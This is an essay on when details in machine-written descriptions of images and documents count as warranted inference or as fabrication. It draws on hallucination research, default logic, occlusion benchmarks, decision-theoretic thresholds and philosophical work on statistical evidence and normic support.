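# Where warranted inference ends and fabrication begins in machine descriptions

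## What a description can add to its source

AI models can describe photographs, recordings, conversations and documents, and people act on these descriptions. A blind reader may know a news photograph only through its machine-written caption, and a manager may know a meeting only through its summary. The descriptions routinely include details that are not in the *source*, meaning the material the model was given to describe. A careful person would also have added some of these details, while others are invented. Researchers call unsupported model output *hallucination*, but they disagree on whether the term covers both kinds of addition.

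A model might describe a man in a street photograph as "standing" on a corner when the photograph shows him only from the chest up. He could be sitting on a high stool, but hardly anyone would object to the word.

In an office memo about a delayed product launch, a manager notes that another team delivered its part on 24 March, three weeks after the 3 March deadline. A model describes the memo as written "to shift blame". Those words aren't in the memo, and most readers would want to know what the description was based on.

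### Four kinds of content

*Observed content* is what the source shows or states, such as the man's grey coat or the two dates in the memo. A *strict consequence* must be true if the observed content is right. The two dates imply "three weeks late" even if the memo never uses those words, but if one of the dates is a typing error, the consequence is wrong too.

An *inference* here is a statement about something the source does not show, drawn from what it does show and general knowledge. Describing the man as "standing" is an inference, based on the knowledge that people on street corners mostly stand. It relies on a default, a rule that supports a conclusion in normal circumstances unless there is evidence against it. An inference can be wrong even when the description gets every visible detail right. A description can also add *detail with no support*, such as a name for the man when nothing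 in the picture gives one.

Inference can be difficult to distinguish from unsupported detail. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had to define the difference in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* for the annotators, mostly university students, who marked errors in 20,000 answers to questions about images. Their instructions define a hallucination as text that is inaccurate, "or more specific than it should be", given the image. If a model writes "This is a beach in Thailand" about a picture of some tropical beach, the annotator marks the claim. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, even though the tower doesn't prove the location, since Las Vegas has a half-size copy. In "The man is a teacher", the annotator marks "teacher" unless the image makes the job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a classroom of students. The same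 sentence can therefore be a fair inference from one image and an unsupported detail about another, so annotators have to check it against the image.

Support also comes in degrees. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), a dataset of inferences from images, includes some 19,000 human ratings of candidate inferences on a three-point scale. The lowest rating is for statements that are irrelevant or verifiably incorrect. The highest is for statements that are both probably true and supported by the highlighted part of the image. It is very probable that the man on the corner owns a phone, but little in the picture supports that inference.

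### Warrant and truth

*Warrant* is support, from the source and from sound general knowledge, that is good enough to justify stating an inference. People dispute how good is good enough. Wherever the threshold lies, warrant and truth come apart in both directions. Suppose that the street scene does warrant "standing":

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | "He is standing", and he was | "He is standing", but he was on a high stool |
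| **Unwarranted** | "His name is Peter", and by chance it is | "His name is Peter", but it is Ahmed |

A *fabrication* is an unobserved detail presented as fact without warrant. Every cell in the bottom row is a fabrication, including the one where the name is correct.

Philosophers have familiar examples of both justified false beliefs and unjustified true ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), Henry drives through a county full of facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has no reason to suspect a trick, so he is justified each time he believes he sees a barn, but he is almost always wrong. When he happens to look at the county's one real barn, he is justified and right, yet it still seems odd to say that he knows it is a barn, because he is right by luck. In the same article, William flips a coin, is confident on no particular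 basis that it will land tails, and turns out to be correct.

Language models often supply specific details that they have no basis for. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A few hundred more attempts might well have produced the right day, but that answer would have been no better founded than the other three.

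Someone who finds the man in the photograph and asks whether he was standing will learn whether the description was true, but has to go back to the photograph to learn whether it was warranted.

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, examined a similar fault in ordinary talk. He retells a story in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein visited a friend after her tonsil operation, and she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant, but he thinks he can see what provoked it. Her description is "too specific" for what she knows, and the complaint is less that she got something wrong than that "she is not even trying" to get it right. For machine descriptions, asking whether the description is too specific is more useful, because it is usually easy to tell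 whether a photograph supports a name, while people dispute whether a model tries to do anything.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Research on summarization uses another division, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators sort the hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles into these two types. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the usual definitions. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, as when the article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination "can neither be supported nor contradicted by the source". For example, the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article doesn't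 mention them.

The intrinsic class is fairly uniform, but the extrinsic class mixes correct additions with invented ones, as an example from Maynez and colleagues shows. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. An early GPT-based system referred in its summary to the "2016 London mayoral election" and to a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. Both details are extrinsic hallucinations. There is no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, but the year is right. Anyone who follows British politics could have worked it out from the candidates, and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary also included it.

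Maynez and colleagues exempted anything that a reader can infer from the document. That covers strict consequences and probably some short steps beyond them. But most inferences, like the one about the year, also draw on general knowledge, and the exemption doesn't cover those.

In 2020 the mixture did little harm, because over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. Newer models make it harder to live with. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, studied summaries by ten models and set apart "benign" hallucinations, which have the backing of world knowledge, common sense or logic and which a reader would accept. In about a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, benign additions were the worst thing the annotators found. The model came fourth of ten for avoiding unwanted hallucinations, and tied for seventh once questionable and benign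 ones counted against it as well. (Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates are not typical, but the change of rank makes the point.)

Their split still doesn't separate warranted content from unwarranted content. The extrinsic class includes only content that is not supported by the passage, not inferable from it, and not factual, so it excludes inventions that happen to be true. The annotators, most of them specialists, also had trouble agreeing on questionable cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 when separating clean summaries from those with unwanted hallucinations, and 0.58 when questionable cases were added as a separate class. They reached these scores after discussing their differences, and in the first round agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

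Recent papers use "extrinsic" in different senses, so readers have to check which one is meant. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output that is inconsistent with a model's training data. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older meaning, in which the output is compared with the source.

### No agreed meaning for "hallucination"

The broader term, "hallucination", is used even less consistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. The word meant any factual error in 40% of the papers, only a confident factual error in 35%, output unfaithful to the document or context provided in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024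 review of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases, which also found no consistent usage.

These definitions lead to different conclusions about the man in the street. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so "standing" is a hallucination if he was actually on a stool, even if the inference was sensible, and "Peter" is not one if the guess happens to be right. Under source-based definitions, "Peter" is a hallucination whatever his name is, and whether "standing" is one depends on how generously one reads "supported". These definitions come closest to the line between warranted and unwarranted, but they tend to leave "supported" vague.

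Researchers also disagree about how to treat hedged claims. Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer that openly expresses doubt. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty differ, and four had distinguished them in their own work. Mickus and colleagues' annotators instead leave the hedge unmarked and judge the claim behind it, so the "possibly" in "possibly a beach in Thailand" does not excuse the claim if it is wrong.

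Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, think that people disagree about what counts as hallucination mostly because they don't state their standards. In their example, a model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify its "reference world", what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An evaluator then splits the output into atomic claims, the smallest separately checkable statements, and labels each true, false or unknown. One false claim makes the output a hallucination.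 They add that an evaluator should treat "X is likely true" and "X is true" as different claims.

This resolves the Holmes case but is less help with invention, because invented details can be labelled "unknown". In another of their examples, a model gives Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, a population of two million. That claim is labelled "unknown", so it would not by itself make the answer a hallucination, though it is a fabrication by the standard of warrant.

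### Only what is there, or what a sensible observer would say

The definitions reflect two ideals of what a description is for. One is to describe only what is there. The best argument for this ideal is that the reader often cannot see the source, so she cannot tell inferences from observations when both are written in the same voice. If she gets only the observations, she can draw her own conclusions, perhaps with knowledge of the situation that the model lacks. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* acknowledges that extrinsic additions can be correct and helpful, but reports that most of the literature treats them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

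The other ideal is to describe the source as a sensible observer would. Maynez and colleagues favor this ideal, arguing that people naturally use background knowledge when they write summaries and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. They accept additions that improve the summary and are factual given the document and that knowledge. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) goes further and calls some forms of hallucination highly desirable. One chart in that study had a grey dashed line labelled "Human", which the model described as the benchmark for human-level performance, although the chart does not state this. A description that gave only the line's appearance and label would be accurate but of little use to a person who cannot see the chart.

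Both ideals have trouble setting limits on description. Recognising a thing already goes beyond what is strictly visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a park bench who mistakes a robot in a field for a dog, because nobody could tell it from a real dog by sight. A describer who strictly followed "only what is there" could report only coloured shapes. Leaving things out can mislead as well, since "the upper part of a man is visible on a corner" could suggest a crime scene. The ideal of the sensible observer sets no point at which inference should stop, and someone who reads the memo as blame-shifting presumably feels sensible too.

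In practice the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Mickus and colleagues accept "Paris" despite their strict definition, and Maynez and colleagues reject Zac Goldwin despite their generous one. They could agree about the beach in Thailand. Cases like "standing" and "to shift blame" are harder, because people can differ over how much support an inference needs, and over whether a describer who has that support may state the inference flatly or should add "probably".

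## Default reasoning from the seen to the unseen

"Standing" is a reasonable word for the man on the corner, but a wider print of the same photograph could show him sitting on a stool. Anyone who saw that print would withdraw "standing" but could keep the rest of the description, including the grey coat and the corner. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such an argument as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid", and traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that in everyday matters people rely on generalizations that are true only "for the most part".

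A strict consequence, such as "three weeks late" in the office memo, still follows no matter what premises are added. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. Defaults lack it. In a standard classroom example, which Maurice Pagnucco uses in lecture slides on knowledge representation, a listener hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies, then hears that Tweety is an emu and concludes the opposite, although Tweety is still a bird.

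It is hard to describe anything without defeasible steps. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock imagines someone in a courtyard between two clock towers who looks at one clock, turns to the other, and reports that they agree. Nobody can look at both at once, so the report depends on the defeasible assumption that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. Pollock argues that we could not have learned to assume this kind of stability from observation alone, because we already need that assumption to recognise a thing as the same thing from one moment to the next.

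### Reiter's default rule

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, gave defaults a precise form; the journal version followed in 1980. A default rule has three parts:

*prerequisite : justification / conclusion*

Someone who accepts the prerequisite may accept the conclusion, as long as the justification is consistent with everything else she accepts. The name "justification" is a little misleading, because this part needs no evidence in its favour. It only has to be free of contradiction. In most applications the justification and the conclusion are the same statement, as in the rule behind "standing":

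*the photograph shows x on a street corner : x is standing / x is standing*

If a photograph shows a man on a street corner, the describer may conclude that he is standing unless something she knows rules it out. Reiter thought it best to view such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may well modify or reject.

"Everything else she accepts" includes conclusions she has already drawn from other defaults, which makes the definition somewhat circular. Reiter's logic handles this with *extensions*. An extension is a consistent set of statements that contains the known facts, whatever follows from them by ordinary logic, and the conclusion of every applicable default, unless that conclusion contradicts the rest of the set. For a photograph, an extension is roughly one coherent account of the whole scene. Some combinations of facts and defaults have several extensions that contradict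 one another, and some have none.

### The cropped photograph

A *defeater* is information that removes the support for a conclusion reached by default. Pollock explains the main kinds with a story about swans. Someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think that her conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is not evidence about the colour of swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. It is an *undercutting* defeater, a reason to doubt that Herbert's saying something indicates that it is true.

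Suppose that the photograph of the man also shows a wheelchair handle at its lower edge, just behind his shoulder. The handle rebuts "standing", because it is a reason to think that he is sitting. It also brings in a default of its own:

*the photograph shows a wheelchair handle behind x's shoulder : x is sitting / x is sitting*

Reiter's original logic does not settle the clash. It allows one extension in which the man is standing and another in which he is sitting, and on the usual reading the reasoner may pick either. This would be a poor policy for a describer, since two models could both follow the rules and give opposite descriptions of the same photograph.

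Most people would settle the conflict by *specificity*, the principle that a rule about a narrower group beats a rule about a wider one. People on street corners mostly stand, but people on street corners with a wheelchair handle behind their shoulder mostly sit, and the man belongs to both groups. In *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985), Poole formalized default reasoning that prefers more specific knowledge to general knowledge. The philosopher John Horty later extended Reiter's logic with priorities between rules, and these have the same effect here. Pollock accepts specificity for statistical generalizations like these, but not for all defaults.

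Some clashes have no such solution. Suppose there is a café parasol above the man's head instead of the handle. People under café parasols mostly sit and people on street corners mostly stand, but neither group contains the other, and a describer may not know whether people on corners under parasols mostly sit or stand. In a similar case from Pollock, Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, and then Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and says that it isn't. Pollock thinks that the people in the room should form no belief about whether it is raining. Likewise, the describer should mention the parasol but not say whether the man is sitting or standing.

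Suppose instead that the credit line calls the picture a studio composite. The photographer shot the man indoors and added the street afterwards. The picture still shows a man on a corner, and people on corners still mostly stand, but the street is no longer a clue to how this man was posed. The credit line is an undercutting defeater, so the describer should delete "standing". Unlike the wheelchair handle, it gives her no reason to write "sitting" instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reiter's logic cannot represent undercutting. In Horty's version, the credit line would lower the weight of the street-corner rule until the rule no longer applied.

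Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If a closer look shows that the handle belongs to an empty wheelchair parked behind the man, the reason for "sitting" disappears and "standing" is warranted again.

### When absence counts as evidence

So far the defeaters have been things the describer can see or read. A describer may also be tempted to draw conclusions from what a picture leaves out. Database designers do this with the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything the records do not state or imply as false. If an airline's database lists no flight at a certain time, there is none. The assumption works because the airline means to list every flight and its customers know that.

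A photographer doesn't intend to record everything in a scene. The frame cuts off part of the street, and people and cars hide whatever is behind them. Under a closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false, a man on the corner whose legs are hidden would have no legs. He would also be alone, which is more plausible, but a friend could be waiting just outside the frame. Documents are incomplete too. If an office memo gives no reason for a delay, there may still have been one.

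A model can infer that something is absent if it would have been visible had it been there. If a photograph shows a man's whole head and no hat, he isn't wearing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar inference about oneself, in which a person may conclude that he has no sister because he would know if he had one. *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can tell "visible" from "present", lists several reasons a photograph may not show something that is there. The evidence may be behind something, out of frame, too small or too dark.

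"Standing" implies that there is no occupied wheelchair below the frame. The support for this is that people on corners usually stand. The lack of a visible wheelchair adds no support, because the picture would not have shown one.

Models sometimes take the visible part of a thing for the whole. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) added computer-generated objects to 1,365 photographs, often so that they covered part of something else. They then tested 22 models with 4,588 questions. The simplest question was whether an object, such as a bottle, was partly hidden. Human volunteers were right 96.7% of the time and the best model 76.9%, while many models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models tended to answer "no", and often answered "yes" only when the evidence was overwhelming. When they had to choose the right description of a partly hidden object, their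 average accuracy fell from 57.3% for lightly covered objects to 36.8% for heavily covered ones. The test leaves out objects that run past the edge of the picture, so it doesn't directly address the case of the man on the corner.

### A test for the describer

This suggests testing any inference in a description by naming the default, pointing to the clue in the source that triggers it, and looking for defeaters. "Standing" passes if there is no handle, parasol or revealing credit line. "His name is Peter" fails because no sensible default leads from a face and a grey coat to a name. "To shift blame" at least has a clue, the two dates. But the default would have to be something like "managers who record another team's lateness are normally shifting blame", and few people would accept that once they had to spell it out, since managers also note dates when they need a record.

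Perez and Fusco (2026), in *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators*, applied a similar rule when they had models count pedestrian entrances in street photographs from the outskirts of Nice. An entrance partly hidden by something in the foreground counts only if there are enough visual cues. They also discuss a delivery van that blocks the ground floor of a building, where a sign above the van can be a clue that there are shops behind it.

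How well a describer can check for defeaters depends on how much the image shows. A full-length photograph would show a stool or a wheelchair, but one cropped at the chin would hide almost anything that could count against "standing", so the inference might survive only because the crop removed the evidence against it. A describer should therefore ask whether the image would have shown a defeater if there had been one. A very tight crop would not have, and the inference then rests almost entirely on the default.

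The test also doesn't show what is worth mentioning. "He owns a phone" passes because most adults own one and the man is visibly an adult, but it would be unnecessary in almost any caption.

### Counting behind a black box

Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, measured how well models infer hidden things when the default is clear. They took 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bread rolls in rows, and covered some of them with a black box. They also made 1,250 simpler images of dots and squares. The prompt told the model to assume that the pattern continued behind the box and asked for the total number of objects. Pothiraj and colleagues think the task would be unreasonable without a pattern, because if a box covers part of a random pile of coins, it is hard to say whether there are any coins under it.

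They scored each answer by dividing the gap between the model's count and the true count by the sum of the two. In one photograph OpenAI's GPT-4o counted 23 bottle caps where there were 19, an error of 4/42, or about 9.5%. An answer with no definite number scored 100%. The average errors, in percent, were:

| | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Dots and squares, no box | Dots and squares, with box |
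|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Three students (100 images of each type) | – | 3.8 | – | 0.9 |

Every model did worse with the box, but the models were also bad at counting what they could see, so the scores mix errors in counting with errors in inferring what was hidden. To separate the two, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models the coordinates of the visible objects as text. The average error on photographs with a box fell from 25.7% to 17.3%. When the models also got the coordinates of the hidden objects, which left nothing to infer, it fell to 10.0%.

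The wrong answers were also systematic. On the dots and squares, GPT-4o too often answered 8, 9, 10 or 12, which all fill a grid or are common group sizes. It may have relied more on general expectations about how many things come in a group than on the pattern in the image, which is the more specific evidence.

Pothiraj and colleagues also tested CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects. On 149 of the photographs, the box raised its error from 3.2% to 10.3%, which was still lower than the error of any of the four models. CountGD thus came closer to the true total than models that tried to infer the hidden objects. This gives some support to describing only what is visible, at least when the describer is bad at inference, though the students did very well by inferring.

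Later work has narrowed the gap for specialised counters. In *Beyond Visible Evidence*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) extended CountGD with a component that estimates what the program would have registered in the hidden area. In their tests on the CAPTURe photographs, the error fell from 37.7% to 15.0%. Training CountGD on partly covered images, without the new component, reduced it to 18.2%. They used a different set-up, so these figures are not comparable with the ones above. They warn that inference from patterns may be less reliable in natural scenes, where objects are less orderly.

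The four general models in CAPTURe date from 2024, and current ones count well. In November 2026, Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 92.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 92.3%. These scores measure ordinary counting, which is only half of the CAPTURe task. Recent evidence on hidden objects is less encouraging. In *SceneFunRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 855 cases that required inferring an unseen object's location from an instruction and common sense, and called the ability "unstable" in current models.

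Models also miss defeaters in plain view. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) gave them images of objects that lacked an essential part and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They often reported it as visible. Objects of that kind normally have the part, so the default is sound, but the image rebuts it. This is a worse mistake than a bad guess about what is under a box, because the image showed the answer.

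### Which defaults are sound

The CAPTURe prompt supplies the default. A describer usually has to supply her own, and default logic has no rule for choosing one. "A woman in scrubs is normally a nurse" and "a man in scrubs is normally a doctor" have the same form as the rule about street corners, so Reiter's logic applies them in the same way. A stereotyped caption can therefore pass for careful reasoning. Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock's theory has no standard for a good reason except intuition about how a reasonable person would respond to a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection applies equally to default logic. It also applies to the describer's test, which makes the rule explicit but still requires someone to judge it.

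Teaching slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) distinguish several sorts of generalization that a default rule can express. A *statistical* default holds for most cases, such as people in Quebec speaking French. A *prototypical* default describes the typical case, such as owls hunting at night. A *conversational* default holds unless the speaker says otherwise.

Statistical defaults are the best justified for describing photographs, because someone could check them by counting, for example, how many people on street corners are standing. Prototypes are riskier, since the first case that comes to mind may not be the most common. Conversational defaults depend on a speaker who would have mentioned an exception, and a photograph has no such speaker. Even a true generalization may be useless. On one analysis, "birds fly" would stay true if a freak accident left all surviving birds flightless,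 but it would then be a terrible basis for describing any particular bird.

Preferring the more specific rule can make matters worse, because people have usually seen fewer members of a narrower group, which leaves more room for prejudice. The rule about women in scrubs is no more trustworthy for being more specific than a rule about hospital staff in general. It is a hunch, and Poole's formulation gives priority to more specific *knowledge*.

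Even with good statistics, we would still have to decide how high a frequency must be to justify an inference. Pollock lets us infer that a thing has a feature if the probability is "high", yet he denies that we may conclude a ticket in a fair lottery will lose, even when there are a million tickets.

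## Why high probability may not be enough

Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a woman in scrubs on a hospital ward. It assigns a 95% probability to her being a nurse, and it would be right about 95 of every 100 such women. Whether it may write "she is a nurse" could depend only on how much harm a mistake would do.

Decision theory turns that thought into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the statement is true, *b* the benefit to readers if it is true, and *c* the cost if it is false, with silence counting as zero. The expected value of the statement is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when

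*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

In a private photo archive, where the word mostly helps the owner find the picture again, a wrong word might do about as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then one half, and 95% is well above it. In a news report about a fatal medication error on the ward, "nurse" could direct suspicion at the wrong person. If the harm from that mistake is 50 times the benefit of the correct word, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%, and a model that is 95% sure should leave the word out. At 95% the odds of being right are 19 to 1, so the word is worth including whenever the harm from a mistake is less than 19 times the benefit.

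The model could also write "probably a nurse". Suppose this hedged version keeps 80% of the benefit of being right and 20% of the harm of being wrong, and that a wrong flat statement does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If silence is the only alternative, the flat statement needs a probability above 80%. With the hedge available, the flat statement is best above 94%, and the hedge is best between 50% and 94%. These figures are illustrative, but any hedge that removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit raises the probability the flat statement needs.

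### Lottery tickets and gatecrashers

Lotteries cast doubt on the rule's assumption that only probability and the harm from a mistake matter. If someone holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery and has not heard the result, she can say that her ticket has almost certainly lost. But saying "it lost" seems improper, although the chance that it is true is 99.9999%. The flat statement sounds wrong even if nobody cares about the ticket, so reducing the harm from a mistake doesn't help much.

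In *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a computer that picks its background colour at random whenever it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner switches it on and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who doesn't know the colour is random, walks in and sees a blue screen. If asked about the colour, Bruce may say "it's blue", while the owner ought to say that it is overwhelmingly likely to be blue but that he hasn't seen it. Yet Bruce is more likely to be wrong, because odd lighting and faulty eyesight are more common than one in a million. A model that adds a detail because such details are usually true is in the owner's position.

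In another case, which Smith adapts in his book *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), 100 people attend a concert for which the organisers sold only one ticket. Joe was there, and we know nothing else about him, so the probability that he gatecrashed is 99%. Few people would tell his employer that he gatecrashed, and courts in many countries would not accept the statistic as proof. But if a witness said that she clearly saw Joe climb the fence, most people would believe her and repeat it, even though witnesses lie or make mistakes more than 1% of the time.

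In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann uses a version in which 1,000 people are in the seats at a rodeo and only 300 have paid, so there is a 70% probability that a random spectator is a gatecrasher. He estimates that eyewitness testimony would make this about as probable. In most common-law countries, a civil claim officially has to be only more than 50% probable, yet courts consistently reject claims based on statistics alone. If they didn't, the organisers could sue everyone in the arena and win each time, including against the 300 who had paid.

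A defender of the cost rule can reply that our reluctance to rely on statistics is an irrational prejudice that we should overcome. Smith concedes that this may be so, but he thinks it is worth finding out what a theory would look like if the reluctance were reasonable.

### When a mistake would need explaining

If Joe is innocent despite the witness's testimony, something unusual must have happened, such as the witness lying or mistaking someone else for him. But he could be innocent despite the statistic without anything unusual happening, since somebody had to be the person with the ticket. Smith builds his theory on this difference. Evidence *normically supports* a claim when the claim's falsity, given that evidence, would call for a special explanation, and Smith holds that a belief needs normic support to be justified. He ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and a claim has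 normic support if it is true in all the most normal worlds where the evidence holds.

Here, whether an event is "normal" depends on whether it needs a special explanation, not on how often it happens. Smith imagines a man called Tim who would normally be home by six, but roadworks have delayed him day after day. Tim may now be late more often than not, but each late arrival still needs an explanation that an arrival at six would not.

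For descriptions, this separates claims that may be equally probable:

| Claim | Basis | If the claim is false | Normic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She is a nurse" | Her badge reads "Registered Nurse" | She borrowed the badge, or she is an actor | Yes |
| "She works in health care" | She is wearing scrubs on a ward | The ward is a film set, or she is in costume | Yes |
| "She is a nurse" | 95% of women in scrubs at this hospital are nurses | She is one of the other 5% | No |

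The visible scrubs suggest only that the woman works in health care. To conclude that she is a nurse, the describer also relies on the base rate, the share of women in health care who are nurses. The describer can easily miss this because she may feel that the clothes alone support the whole claim.

Smith's account also makes it harder than default reasoning did to justify saying that the man at the street corner is standing. Most people at corners stand, but for Smith that is not enough. A man in a wheelchair at a corner would be unusual, but his being there wouldn't need explaining. A clue about this particular man would give the describer better support. If his head is level with those of the people walking past, he could be sitting only on something unusually high, and that would need explaining.

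### The student at the bullfight

Blome-Tillmann argues that bare statistics sometimes create a need for explanation. In his example, 98% of insects are threatened by climate change but the bark beetle isn't, and a biologist would want to know why. There would be nothing to explain if someone had drawn an insect at random and it was one of the 2%. He thinks the original gatecrasher case seems to support Smith's view only because the organisers picked the defendant at random.

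So he changes the selection. The organisers of a bullfight sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student. Again 1,000 people attended and 300 paid, and anonymous activists left flyers in the arena claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. Of people aged 20 to 25, 86% disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis paid, one would wonder whether his sister was performing, he was writing a term paper, or he had some other reason to be there. If he gatecrashed as a protester, his presence makes sense. On Smith's definition, the evidence therefore normally supports the claim that Luis gatecrashed, but a court should obviously not find against him on that basis.

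A defender of Smith could say that students go to all sorts of events and that a paid ticket needs no special explanation. This is hard to settle because Smith leaves the notion of needing an explanation intuitive. That is also a practical worry for describers, since someone who has never met a female surgeon may feel that a woman surgeon needs explaining, and may then count "nurse" as well supported. Smith distinguishes between what happens to surprise a person and what is abnormal given the evidence, but a prejudiced describer is badly placed to tell the two apart.

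Perhaps we should ask what explains the evidence, rather than what would explain an error. Belkoniene (2019), in *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence*, argues that Smith's cases, judged by Smith's own standards for choosing a theory, favour an *explanationist* view of justification, on which, roughly, a claim is justified by its place in a good explanation of the evidence. The woman's being a nurse explains why her badge reads "Registered Nurse", but not why 95% of the women in scrubs at her hospital are nurses.

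Blome-Tillmann tries to repair Smith's definition along similar lines and shows that the details are difficult. If the claim has to explain all the evidence, even the eyewitness case fails, because the defendant's gatecrashing does not explain why the rodeo issued no tickets. If it has to explain only part of the evidence, the statistical evidence passes the test when the defendant, unknown to the court, set off the whole gatecrashing, because his guilt would then explain the statistic that was too weak to convict him. Blome-Tillmann concludes that it is a mistake to look for a special type of evidence and that the solution must start from knowledge.

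Smith denies that DNA evidence gives normic support in "cold hit" cases, where the police find a suspect by searching a database. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if this is right, virtually no other evidence used at trial gives it either. Smith replied in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* by explaining what his account implies for DNA, fingerprints and eyewitness identifications. A similar question arises when a model names a stranger because his face resembles one in a large collection, since a chance resemblance may need no special explanation.

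### One mistake somewhere

Littlejohn and Dutant, in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, raise a problem for Smith's theory that doesn't involve selection. On that theory, everything a person justifiably believes must be true together in the most normal worlds. In their example, an eye doctor shows a patient a long series of clear letters, then tells her that she did very well and made exactly one mistake. It would be abnormal for any given answer to be wrong, or for the doctor to be wrong, but the answers and the doctor's remark cannot all be true.

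Smith could say that some answers lose their support and others keep it, but the patient can't tell which. Or he could treat them all alike, but then she may no longer believe any of them, only that nearly all are right. Littlejohn and Dutant show the problem with this using a judge who learns from an informant that exactly one of her verdicts, over years of trials, was mistaken. On this view, she could no longer believe that any particular prisoner was guilty. She would be in the same position as if 99 of 100 prisoners had attacked a guard and nobody knew which one held back. Normic support was attractive because it distinguished that kind of statistic from good individual evidence, and here the distinction disappears. Most picture editors also wouldn't withdraw 100 careful captions on learning that one of them, they didn't know which, contained an error.

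One possible repair is to count only the evidence relevant to each claim. The doctor's remark would then not affect the claims about individual letters. But Smith would have to give up most of his logic, including the principle that someone with justification for "P and Q" also has justification for P.

In *Risky belief* (2023), Smith defends the principle that someone with justification for several claims also has justification for their conjunction. He accepts its "most alarming consequence", that people can have justification for believing things that are unlikely to be true. A description with 20 independent inferences, each 95% probable, has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. If each inference has normic support, then on Smith's view someone with the evidence has justification for believing the whole description, although it probably contains a mistake. A threshold on probability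 avoids this result, but only by allowing someone to accept all 20 statements but not the description that combines them.

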